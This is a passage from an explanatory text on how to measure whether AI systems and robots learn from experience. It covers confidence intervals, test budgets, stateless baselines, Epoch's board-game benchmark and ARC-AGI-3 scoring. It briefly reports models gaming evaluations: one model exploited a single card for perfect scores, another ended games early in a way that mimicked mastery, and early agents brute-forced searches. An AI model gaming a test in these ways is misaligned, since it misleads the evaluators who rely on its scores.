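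More experience doesn't always reduce the effect of luck either. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave language models up to 128 examples, some with the reasoning written out. To measure the effect of order, they gave two 14-billion-parameter models the same examples in five random orders. As the number of examples grew, order mattered less on classification tasks but more on mathematics and story problems with written-out reasoning. Examples that resembled the question also helped in classification but hurt in reasoning, perhaps because two problems can look alike but need different methods. Neither group tested the largest commercial models, so it is unclear how much luck still affects their results.

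For the warehouse robot, a support set is one complete learning run, which starts with an empty memory and lasts five attempts. If the robot slides on its first attempt, it may move more slowly on the other four and never find the fast route. To measure how much that first attempt affects the result, the maker has to erase the memory and let the robot learn the same warehouse again.

### Intervals that reuse the same images

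Published few-shot results usually have very small margins of error, often below one percentage point. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that readers are likely to misinterpret many of these margins.

A typical evaluation draws 600 tasks from one collection of images, each with five classes and, per class, five support and 15 query images. The researchers take the standard deviation σ of the accuracy over the tasks and report a margin of 1.96σ/√600. That formula assumes the tasks are independent. But each task uses 100 images, and the test part of DTD, a collection of photographs of textures, contains only 840, so the 600 tasks use each image about 71 times on average. Drawing more tasks from the same 840 photographs could make the margin as small as the researchers liked.

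Lafargue and colleagues call the result a closed interval. It shows how much the average would vary with new tasks drawn from the same images. An open interval shows how much it would vary with new images from the same source. To calculate one, Lafargue and colleagues drew tasks that shared no images. DTD has enough images for about eight such tasks. For one classifier, the closed interval was 79.6% ± 0.5 and the open interval was 84.0% ± 4.5. The open margin is nearly nine times as wide, roughly as expected with eight tasks instead of 600.

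The fault depends on the size of the collection. Quickdraw's test part has 7.7 million drawings, so 600 tasks use only a small fraction of them and reuse is rare. The open interval was narrower on Quickdraw (±0.36 against ±0.66) because the collection was large enough for many more than 600 separate tasks.

Wide open intervals make it hard to say which of two methods is better, but a paired test can recover much of the lost precision. Both methods attempt the same tasks, and the analyst averages the difference between their scores on each task. If A and B are the two scores,

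Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference is smaller. Open intervals were conclusive in 57 of 135 comparisons between methods, and paired tests were conclusive in 94. In one case, the usual closed intervals favoured one method and the paired test favoured the other. Pairing helps only with comparisons, so it can't narrow the margin of error around the robot's own failure rate.

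### Dividing a fixed testing effort

A tester with a fixed budget can spend it on more tasks, on more support sets per task, or on more repeats with each support set. Let k be the number of warehouses, s the number of learning runs at each, and m the number of scored deliveries after each run. Let T, S and R be the shares of the variance that come from differences between sites, from luck in the learning runs, and from chance in single deliveries. The test is then worth

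k / (T + S/s + R/(s·m))

independent deliveries. More learning runs reduce only the second and third terms, and more deliveries reduce only the third. More warehouses help with everything.

Suppose that T = 0.2, S = 0.1 and R = 0.7. With one learning run per site, the first two shares add up to the correlation of 0.3 used above. Setting up at a new warehouse takes eight hours, a learning run takes one hour, and a delivery takes four minutes. These made-up figures give the following results for about 240 hours of testing:

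| Warehouses | Learning runs at each | Deliveries per run | Total deliveries | Worth in independent deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 20 | 1,440 | 41 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 25 | 1 | 10 | 250 | 68 |
| 21 | 2 | 10 | 420 | 74 |

The plan with the most deliveries gives the least evidence. The best numbers of runs and deliveries follow from the costs:

s = √((S/T) × (cost of a site / cost of a run))

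m = √((R/S) × (cost of a run / cost of a delivery))

Here s = √(0.5 × 8) = 2 and m = √(7 × 15), or about 10. If a new site cost no more than a learning run, as it might in simulation, s would fall below 1, and the tester should use one run per site and spend the rest of the budget on more sites. The tester won't know T, S and R at the start, but can estimate them roughly from a pilot at a few sites with two or three learning runs each.

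In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) used simulations to choose the number of few-shot language tasks and the number of test examples per task. Whatever the computing budget, they needed more than 60 tasks to bring the actual coverage of their 95% intervals within one percentage point of 95%. Several earlier studies had used ten or fewer. They chose 90 tasks with about 470 test examples each, and gave every method the same tasks so that researchers could run paired tests.

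A claim about rare failures needs a different split. The zero-failure bound depends on the number of sites, so the most efficient plan is one learning run and one judged delivery at each of as many warehouses as possible. At the hours per task given above, 240 hours cover 26 warehouses, and no failures across them would support a failure rate of at most 11%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 warehouses and about 535 hours. A maker who also wants to know how much luck matters can add second learning runs at some of the sites, but should not count them toward the bound.

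The maker should also set aside some trials for finding failures. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, with a program that chose each trial based on the possible harm and the failures seen so far. With 50 trials, the program found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a tester with perfect knowledge could have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. A maker can use the results of such a search to decide what to repair, but has to leave them out of the failure rate, because the program picks scenarios where the robot seems likely to fail.

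## Telling learning from prior knowledge

Suppose the warehouse robot passes at 59 new warehouses without a failure. Its maker can claim a failure rate of at most 5%, but still doesn't know why the robot passed. It may have learned each site in its five attempts, or it may have arrived with a way of finding routes and a braking distance that suit almost any warehouse, so that the attempts made no difference. The distinction matters mostly to customers with unusual buildings, where the robot may have to learn. If it passed the tests using only what it already knew, they provide no evidence that it can.

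A score after practice can't show by itself whether a system learned a skill or already had it. The tester also has to know what the same system would have scored without the practice. Early research on meta-learning showed that a system can easily appear to learn when it isn't learning.

### Networks that ignore their examples

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described networks that do well on every training task while ignoring the support examples. In one of their experiments, a network had to judge from a picture how far an object is turned. Each object is a task, and the support examples show which direction counts as zero for that object. But a network can also store the zero direction of every training object in its weights, recognise the object in the query picture and answer without using the support examples. The outer loop encourages this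 because the query error is low. The network then fails on a new object, because it has no zero direction stored for that object and has never learned to use the support examples.

A system can learn to ignore its support examples whenever one fixed function fits all the training tasks. Developers of classifiers usually prevent this by shuffling the labels. If a cat is class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next, the photograph alone doesn't determine the label, so the network has to use the support examples. Many other problems have no equally simple shuffle, so Yin and colleagues penalized the amount of information about the training tasks that the weights could hold. A tester can check for the fault by giving the system support examples from the wrong task. If its answers stay the same, it wasn't using the examples.

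In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu and colleagues (2020) studied a milder case, feature reuse in MAML networks. When the researchers froze every layer except the last during adaptation, the network did about as well on standard few-shot tests as when all its layers could change. So these networks did use the support examples, but mostly to attach new labels to features they already had. This partly helps a verifier, because a learning procedure that changes only the last layer can produce a much narrower range of policies, which leaves less to check.

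### Gain over the same system without its history

For language-model agents, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turned the comparison into a score. An agent works through a sequence of instances that share one setting, such as 40 questions about the same unfamiliar database. The database is the task, in the sense used so far, and each question is an instance. In a stateful run the agent carries its history from one question to the next, and in a stateless run it starts afresh each time. If rₜ is its reward on instance t with the history, and bₜ is the reward of the same system on the same instance without it, the gain is

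gₜ = rₜ − bₜ

Whatever makes the question easy or hard for that system affects both terms, so it cancels. To compare tasks with different kinds of reward, Asawa and colleagues take the averages r̄ and b̄ and divide by the headroom, which is the distance between the stateless average and the highest average reward obtainable:

normalised gain = (r̄ − b̄) / (r_max − b̄)

In the database task, the agent may send 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of them that it saves. Here is a made-up agent on four questions:

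| Question | Queries without history | Reward | Queries with history | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The agent's average reward is 0.35 without history and 0.60 with it, a gain of 0.25. If the highest obtainable reward is 1, the largest possible gain is 0.65, and the agent achieved 38% of it. With history, the agent earned the same reward on questions 3 and 4, but question 4 was easy, and the agent would have saved 60% of its queries there without knowing anything about the database.

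Dividing by headroom gives an agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 the same 50% as one that improves from 0.10 to 0.55, and gives an agent that drops from 0.90 to 0.80 a score of −100%. When the headroom is small, a little luck produces a large normalised gain or loss.

A system can also show a high gain because it starts with a low score. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system from the same baseline, the stateless score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A customer would want to see both numbers. For example, a system that combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad the model had to keep up to date had a normalised gain of 18.2% but a normalised reward of only 3.5%, so much of its gain made up for a stateless score below GPT-5.4's.

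Subtracting the stateless score doesn't remove every effect of prior knowledge. If the earlier robot with 20 stored routes needs one attempt to recognise which demonstration warehouse it is in, and then fetches the right route, it will show a large gain although it has learned only where it is. An agent might also gain because the history contains examples of the answer format. The tester can measure that effect by giving the agent a history from a different database, since any gain that remains can't come from information about the database being tested. Recognition is harder to rule out, because the test needs something that the system can't have known beforehand, and that depends mostly on how the tester builds the tasks.

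### Six domains with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues admit a task to their benchmark only if it meets three criteria. Any system must start well below the maximum, for reasons that general training can't remove. The task's instances must share hidden structure that helps with later ones. And the agent must get feedback that lets it work out that structure.

The database, for example, holds product reviews in tables with opaque names. It stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and a migration changes some of these conventions halfway through the questions. Even a model that knows a lot about databases has to discover these conventions. In the other five domains, agents resolve 19 issues in one codebase, map the channels in use from 90 radio scans, estimate patient survival across 20 clinical studies, play 120 hands of poker against an opponent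 with fixed weaknesses, and make 12 forecasts of furniture sales. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic, that knowledge from early instances would help in later ones, and that the improvement would be large enough to notice.

According to Asawa and colleagues, stringing together problems from existing benchmarks cannot produce a task that requires learning, because a strong enough model could solve them without learning anything on the way. Mirtaheri and colleagues nevertheless built their streams of jobs in much this way, one of them from 22 existing issues in a code repository. Subtracting a stateless baseline partly answers the objection. If the model already knows the repository from its training, the baseline goes up and there is less left to gain, so the test will tend to understate learning. But the history might also help the model recall a published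 fix that it saw in training, and the test would count that gain as learning.

Each system went through each of the six domains five times, possibly with the instances in a different order, except for one system that the researchers could afford to run only once. The simplest design keeps the whole history in the model's input. Mem0 extracts memories at every step and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each instance. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, summarises a conversation when it gets too long. The table also gives the figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, as of late November 2026. The company helped build the benchmark.

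| System | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Whole history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
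| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but the results vary by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the whole history beat the notepad on both final reward and gain. With GPT-5.4, it beat the notepad and ACE on both measures but beat Mem0 only on reward. Mem0 matched its gain in the paper and exceeded it on the leaderboard. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad beat the whole history on both measures, with a gain of 9.4% against 6.2% in the paper. The margins of error are also wide, and one notepad system's gain doubled from the paper to the leaderboard.

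Those margins come from repeated runs on the same six domains, so they don't show how a system would do in other domains. Results also varied widely around the 25.4% average. The leading system gained clearly on sales and radio scans, but hardly at all on poker, the codebase and the clinical studies. It gained on the database largely because its stateless version often scored zero. No system found the hidden structure in the clinical studies, although the experts had judged that it could be found.

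In the radio task, a program could probably show a good gain just by keeping a list of every channel it had detected. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, and the score counts silent channels as well as active ones, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss the silent ones. Keeping a list is useful, but most people mean more than this when they say a system learns.

Some domains change their conditions partway through. In these, Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first instance after each change separately from the gain on the instances that followed. GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on those first instances. It seems to have improved by meeting the same conditions repeatedly, and it lost most of the benefit when they changed. Sonnet with a notepad did best on the first instances but picked up new information more slowly.

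All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and Snorkel AI still listed the same 12 systems in late November. The closest later evidence is the rise from 28.8% to 49.4% in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which is 29% of the possible gain (20.6 of 71.2 points). The two figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ, the model is small, and 49.4% is the best result from four ways of choosing which past attempts to keep in the input.

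### A board game played thirty times

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, tried to keep prior knowledge out by choosing a game that few people play. Earthborne Rangers is a board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. Epoch uses a part that covers five days of game time, has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The agents got the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the same five days 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and knew that only the final fifth of their playthroughs would count.

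Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results on 1 July. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below one experienced human's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier only because they scored higher from the start. Someone who compared only the final scores would have concluded that AI systems were getting better at learning.

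A flat curve can have several causes, so Epoch looked at how the agents played. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and a random player 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The agents also barely explored. Players build their own decks, which fall into 32 broad types, and the best type may score twice as much as the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and in some cases in all of them. An agent that always plays the same type of deck gets no evidence about the others, even if it could have used that evidence well.

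To separate taking notes from using them, Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide with everything one experienced player could think of. This added between 2 and 3.5 objectives. The agents' own poor notes therefore explained part of the gap to the expert, but the agents also made limited use of good advice. (Epoch later wrote a guide with step-by-step instructions, and that one helped more.)

In playthroughs 21 to 24, shortly before the scored ones, Gemini ended the game as fast as it could. Its losses per round were very low in those games, so someone looking only at the learning curve could mistake them for mastery.

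### What eight more playthroughs add

Epoch changed its method on 27 July, according to the list of updates in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. It now compared two kinds of run instead of reading a curve within one run. In the long kind, the agent has eight playthroughs for practice and two that count. In the short kind, it has only two playthroughs and knows from the beginning that both count. Epoch takes the better of the two scored playthroughs from each kind, and the learning score is the difference between the long and short results. Epoch also raised the number of runs per model from between one and three to at least ten.

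Both kinds of run have to give the agent the same number of scored attempts. Suppose an agent never learns, and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two objectives. On average, the better of two playthroughs will score about 1.1 objectives above the agent's mean, and the best of ten about 3.1 above. If Epoch had compared the best of ten with the best of two, this agent would have appeared to gain about two objectives through luck alone.

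The agent can still learn during the short run by taking notes in its first playthrough and using them in its second, so the learning score measures only what eight more playthroughs add. In July, the models' scores were either negative or too close to zero to distinguish from it.

In August, Epoch found that a harness setting could affect scores as much as learning did. To keep an agent's history within the model's input limit, the harness replaces it with a summary once it reaches a length the tester chooses. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when this happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened near the model's limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives. A tester who changed this setting between the long and short runs could create a false learning effect or completely hide a real one.

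### Fifteen recruits

Flat scores mean more if people improve under the same conditions. Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch recruited 15 people, some of whom already knew the game, from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's makers. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for scoring at least 10 and at least 15 objectives. They played through a text interface on the same game engine as the agents. Two dropped out early, and Epoch left them out of the results. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

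Researchers can't erase a person's memory of earlier playthroughs, so Epoch measured human learning by subtracting the result of the first two playthroughs from the result of the last two. Epoch notes that this may inflate human learning, because the players knew that their first attempts wouldn't count, though it judged from the records of play that they had tried hard anyway. Even so, the human and AI learning scores measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly. To match the AI comparison, Epoch could have told a second group of recruits that their first two playthroughs counted. But because the players' experience varied so much, it would have needed many more than 15 people to detect a difference.

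### The audit

Epoch also hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, which reviewed the first version of the benchmark on 31 July. By Epoch AI's account, the auditor admired the test as a game but found it weakened as a test of learning by "under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up kept the agents from showing what they could do. The agents could carry information forward only through notes and automatic summaries, and both worked badly. They filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them.

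The auditor suggested runs without notes or summaries, to isolate their effect. Epoch replied that the short runs came close to this, and that an agent couldn't practically play without summaries because it needs several per playthrough. The auditor also wanted more playthroughs per run. Epoch tried 18 but stopped in September because the longer runs cost much more and made little difference. It refused to make the agents reorganise their notes or to warn them before a summary, because coping with both is part of the ability it wants to measure. It found the argument for one standard summarising method compelling, but decided to test each model with its own provider's method, as customers would use it.

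Whether Epoch was right to refuse depends on the claim being tested. Someone buying an agent with its standard software wants to know how it learns with that software, including the effect of any bad notes. To show that a model can't learn a given skill, such as a dangerous ability that Epoch's launch report said a system might learn after release, a tester would have to give the model the best set-up anyone can build, because a better harness may appear a month after the test. Epoch accepts that its benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

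### One card

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and scores jumped. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's makers, reports that Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting a single card. The card lets a player avoid much of the careful travel and damage control that Epoch wanted to test. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had discovered its full potential.

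The perfect scores don't show whether the agents learned. The agents can look up every card before they play, so a strong model could spot the trick without any practice. It could also find the trick in its third playthrough and write it down. Astra would do as well with two playthroughs as with ten if it spotted the trick by reading, but much worse with two if it had to find the trick by playing.

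On 22 September Epoch banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. There is a good case for the ban, because a game that anyone can win with one trick measures whether the player found the trick, and a system that already scores 21 has no room to show learning. But the best human recruit had used the same card, and Epoch calls the approach legitimate. If testers remove whatever a new model discovers, they may also remove the evidence that it can make discoveries. To reduce this problem, Epoch checked that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models, and it plans to run new models both with and without the card.

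Under the ban, the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally as high as the best human. They have also become better at learning. In October, Epoch reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one experimental setting, and that other leading models gained between two and three. These results made the July headline, that AI doesn't get better at this game with practice, out of date.

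The gain of five objectives comes from only one of several settings, and it was reported without the two-playthrough score, so nobody else can normalise it. It would be 38% of the headroom if Opus 5.5 had scored 8 with two playthroughs, but 71% if it had scored 14. Epoch has also cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. With five runs of each kind and a standard deviation of three objectives between runs, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±4.4. A gain of five would just exceed that, but a gain of two or three would not.

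Since September, Epoch has analysed its learning experiments internally and published only each model's score after practice. That score combines prior knowledge and learning, so outsiders who want to separate the two have to rely on the gains Epoch chooses to mention.

### Extra chances look like learning

Many tests of learning let a system try the same problem again until it succeeds. Suppose a robot delivers a bin correctly with probability 0.2 and never learns anything. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

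1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A robot given more attempts will succeed more often even if it learns nothing. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, a robot given five attempts per site will succeed at least once at 67% of sites. The right control is therefore the same robot, given five attempts with its memory erased after each. If the robot with its memory intact succeeds at 75% of sites, extra chances explain 47 of the 55 points of improvement over a single attempt, and memory explains 8.

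Retries can also hide learning. Suppose that half of all sites are impossible for the robot and that it succeeds half the time at the others, so it succeeds at 25% of sites on the first attempt. If the tester retries only the sites where the robot failed, two-thirds of those sites are impossible, and a robot that learns nothing will succeed on only 17% of its second attempts. A robot that succeeded on 25% of them would be improving, even though its success rate hadn't changed. Running the control with the same retry rule corrects for this too.

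The control should match the rest of the budget too. In Asawa and colleagues' results, ACE cost more than three times as much per run as GPT-5.4 with its whole history. That money could instead pay for three times as many attempts by an agent without a playbook, or for more thinking time on each attempt.

Software that gives an agent stored lessons can also give it extra chances to get a decision right. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a harness that stores skills and revises them after failures. On a set of customer-service tasks for a retailer, it raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. When the agent drafts an action that would change something, such as an order, Recuris holds the action back and shows the agent a relevant skill, and the agent then drafts again. The agent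 doesn't get this second look when it works alone, so the 17.8-point gain is the effect of the whole harness. To measure what the stored experience contributes, a tester would have to include a comparison run that interrupts the agent at the same moments but shows it nothing useful.

In some cases the control needs a small memory. The hypothetical robot that drives five random routes and keeps the fastest needs no understanding of warehouses, but it does have to record which route was fastest. This is a crude learning procedure, though many customers would be satisfied with it. To find out whether a more sophisticated learner does better, the tester should compare it with a random search that gets the same number of attempts and can also keep its best result.

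### Scoring the first attempt on each later task

Even with a matched control, repeated attempts at one problem don't show whether an agent has learned a broader skill or memorised an answer. An agent that fixes a software fault on its third attempt may remember the exact fix and know nothing more about the code. Scoring only its first attempt at the next fault avoids this problem, because the agent has had no chance to memorise that fix.

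Mirtaheri and colleagues tested their agents on each new job before letting them learn from it, which statisticians call prequential evaluation. The agent makes 16 separate attempts at the job with the same memory and weights, and its score is the share that succeed. Because the score is an average and not the best result, making more attempts gives a more precise estimate without raising it. The agent then learns from the results. It can also make further attempts at the same job and learn from those, but they don't count toward the main score. The researchers repeated everything with the jobs in five random orders, so that a run of easy jobs at the end of one order couldn't be mistaken for progress.

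A tester could let the warehouse robot practise deliveries from some of the shelves and then score its first delivery from each of the others. A robot that had learned the floor and the aisles would do better on those deliveries than a copy that had not practised, while one that had only memorised its practice routes would not. Some customers need only the practised routes, and for them the tester should score those instead.

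Epoch's board game doesn't yet allow such a test. Every playthrough covers the same five days, so an agent could improve by writing down a walkthrough of those days without understanding the game any better. A full campaign runs 20 to 25 days, so after ten playthroughs of the opening, Epoch could have the agent play the later days for the first time and compare it with a copy of the model that has never played.

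## Measuring how fast a system learns

The gain defined in the previous section shows how much a system has learned by some point, usually the end of its budget. A learning curve plots performance against experience, so it also shows when the improvement came. Suppose learner A has a 60% chance of a correct delivery on its first attempt and a 70% chance on its tenth, while learner B goes from 20% to 95%. Each learner's chance rises in equal steps from one attempt to the next.

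| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 7 | Attempt 10 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 60% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Learner B | 20% | 53% | 70% | 95% | 57.5% |

A is the better choice for a customer who allows five attempts, and B is better for one who allows ten. But if every attempt counts, as in the total reward that RL² maximises, A is still ahead after ten. You can't tell any of this from B's final score of 95%. B would have the same final score if it had stayed at 20% for nine attempts and improved only on the tenth, but a customer who allows nine attempts would then never get more than 20% from it.

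Some tests of learning still give only one score, measured after a fixed amount of practice. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model gets five practice runs per task and then works in unfamiliar scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, but that score doesn't show whether the model needed all five runs or would have done as well after one.

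A tester who wants a single number for speed can instead measure how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level. Learner A reaches 70% on its tenth attempt and learner B on its seventh. The tester then has to decide how to handle learners that never reach the level.

### Interactions, computation and money

Experience can be measured in at least three ways. One is the number of interactions, meaning the actions or attempts a system makes on the task. Another is the computation it does between them, and the third is the money spent on both and on any staff involved. A system can often use less of one by using more of another. For example, a robot that slides into a shelf could replay the slide in a simulator overnight, and so need fewer attempts the next day. That would be useful in a warehouse, where every attempt can damage something. A company whose agent repairs software in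 a sandbox may care more about the computing bill.

The software around a model can affect how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much it costs to run. Laurente-Ticong also reports a Robocurve experiment in which an Astra model tried to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. New control software let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average processing cost fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

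### Experience that nobody counted

A learning curve can also leave out some of the experience a system used. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that researchers were reporting how well models did with a handful of examples, but many had used a much larger set of labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few official examples, those prompts did only slightly better on average than randomly picked ones, and much worse than prompts chosen with the extra examples. They concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated how well these models learn from a few examples.

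Choosing the order of the examples can also use data that the reported number leaves out. A developer who searches for a good order on 250 labelled examples, much as Li and colleagues did, and then reports a score "with eight examples" has used 258. Similarly, a robot's maker who tries 30 braking settings at a customer's site has used 30 attempts there before the official five begin.

Comparing a system with people helps show whether its learning speed is impressive. In 2023, DeepMind compared Adaptive Agent (AdA), the successor to RL² mentioned earlier, with human players on 30 hand-made tasks in a simulated 3D world, varying the number of trials. Both improved with more trials, and DeepMind described AdA's adaptation as happening on a human timescale. However, AdA had already trained on an enormous number of tasks in the same kind of world, with the same physics and types of rules.

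### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, measures learning speed by counting interactions. It consists of 135 small games, called environments. Of these, 25 are public, and ARC Prize uses 55 of the private ones to test commercial models. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

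Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The player needs some actions to find out how the game works and others to win, and the score counts both.

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. About ten people played each game once, without having seen it before. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did.

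If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the system took, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. One that takes 20 gets 25%. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. Here is a made-up agent in a game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
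|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 11% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 |

The agent scores 41%. It lost only 6 points for taking three times as many actions as a person on level 1, but 20 points for taking twice as many on level 4. The public games have six to ten levels, so their first levels carry even less weight. The score therefore penalizes slow discovery at the very start only lightly, but heavily penalizes failure to use and extend what the agent found.

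The 1.15 limits how much a system can gain by beating the baseline. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but its formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%. A second cap limits the score for the whole game to the weighted share of levels completed, so the agent above could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%.

Squaring is meant to devalue brute force. The benchmark's 2025 preview ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives the limit as 96,000 steps per game. The top two entries in the preview searched as much of each game as they could to find a winning combination.

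To save money, ARC Prize now stops a system on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. A system that finished with exactly that many actions would get 4% for the level, so ARC Prize considers the lost credit negligible. That is true for the level itself, but a system stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to play the later levels, which it might have played well once it understood the game. This affects slow starters like learner B the most.

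### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize changed the scoring within weeks of the launch. The original baseline was the second-best of the ten human players, and no level could score more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115% (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result, and the very tight baseline made the penalty for this large. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still couldn't reach 100%.

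The change made little difference to the scores at the time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at launch with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. In the April revision of the paper, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%, but the order means very little when scores are this low.

Critics have objected to the comparison with people. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, and reports placed this figure next to AI scores below 1%. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", because the first figure means only that at least two people solved each game, while the second measures efficiency on a squared scale. ARC Prize's records support part of the complaint. In the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Only 2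 of 14 people finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower person's result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize says that its core claim is about solvability, and that an AI score of 100% means matching the median human on every level. Both statements are accurate, but neither shows how an ordinary person would score. The critic's charge is still too strong, because the models of March 2026 were far behind even a 48% baseline, and no reasonable baseline would have closed the gap.

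The other objection is that the cap hides performance well above that of humans. ARC Prize defends the cap with the example of a system that finds a two-action exploit on a level where people need 20 actions. Without a cap, that one level would outweigh the rest of the game. This is a good reason for a cap, but a system that needs half as many actions as a person gets the same score as one that needs a tenth as many. Publishing the action counts alongside the score solves most of this problem.

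Finally, the score counts actions but leaves out computation and harm. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the rules don't penalize computation, however long a system thinks between moves. ARC Prize chose to count actions partly because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, and partly because fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. The second reason doesn't apply to every task. A robot that crashes into a rack on its only attempt does more harm than one that drives slowly ten times.

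### From under 1% to 99.9%

The scores stayed below 1% into the spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't got past that mark either. They then rose quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
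| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
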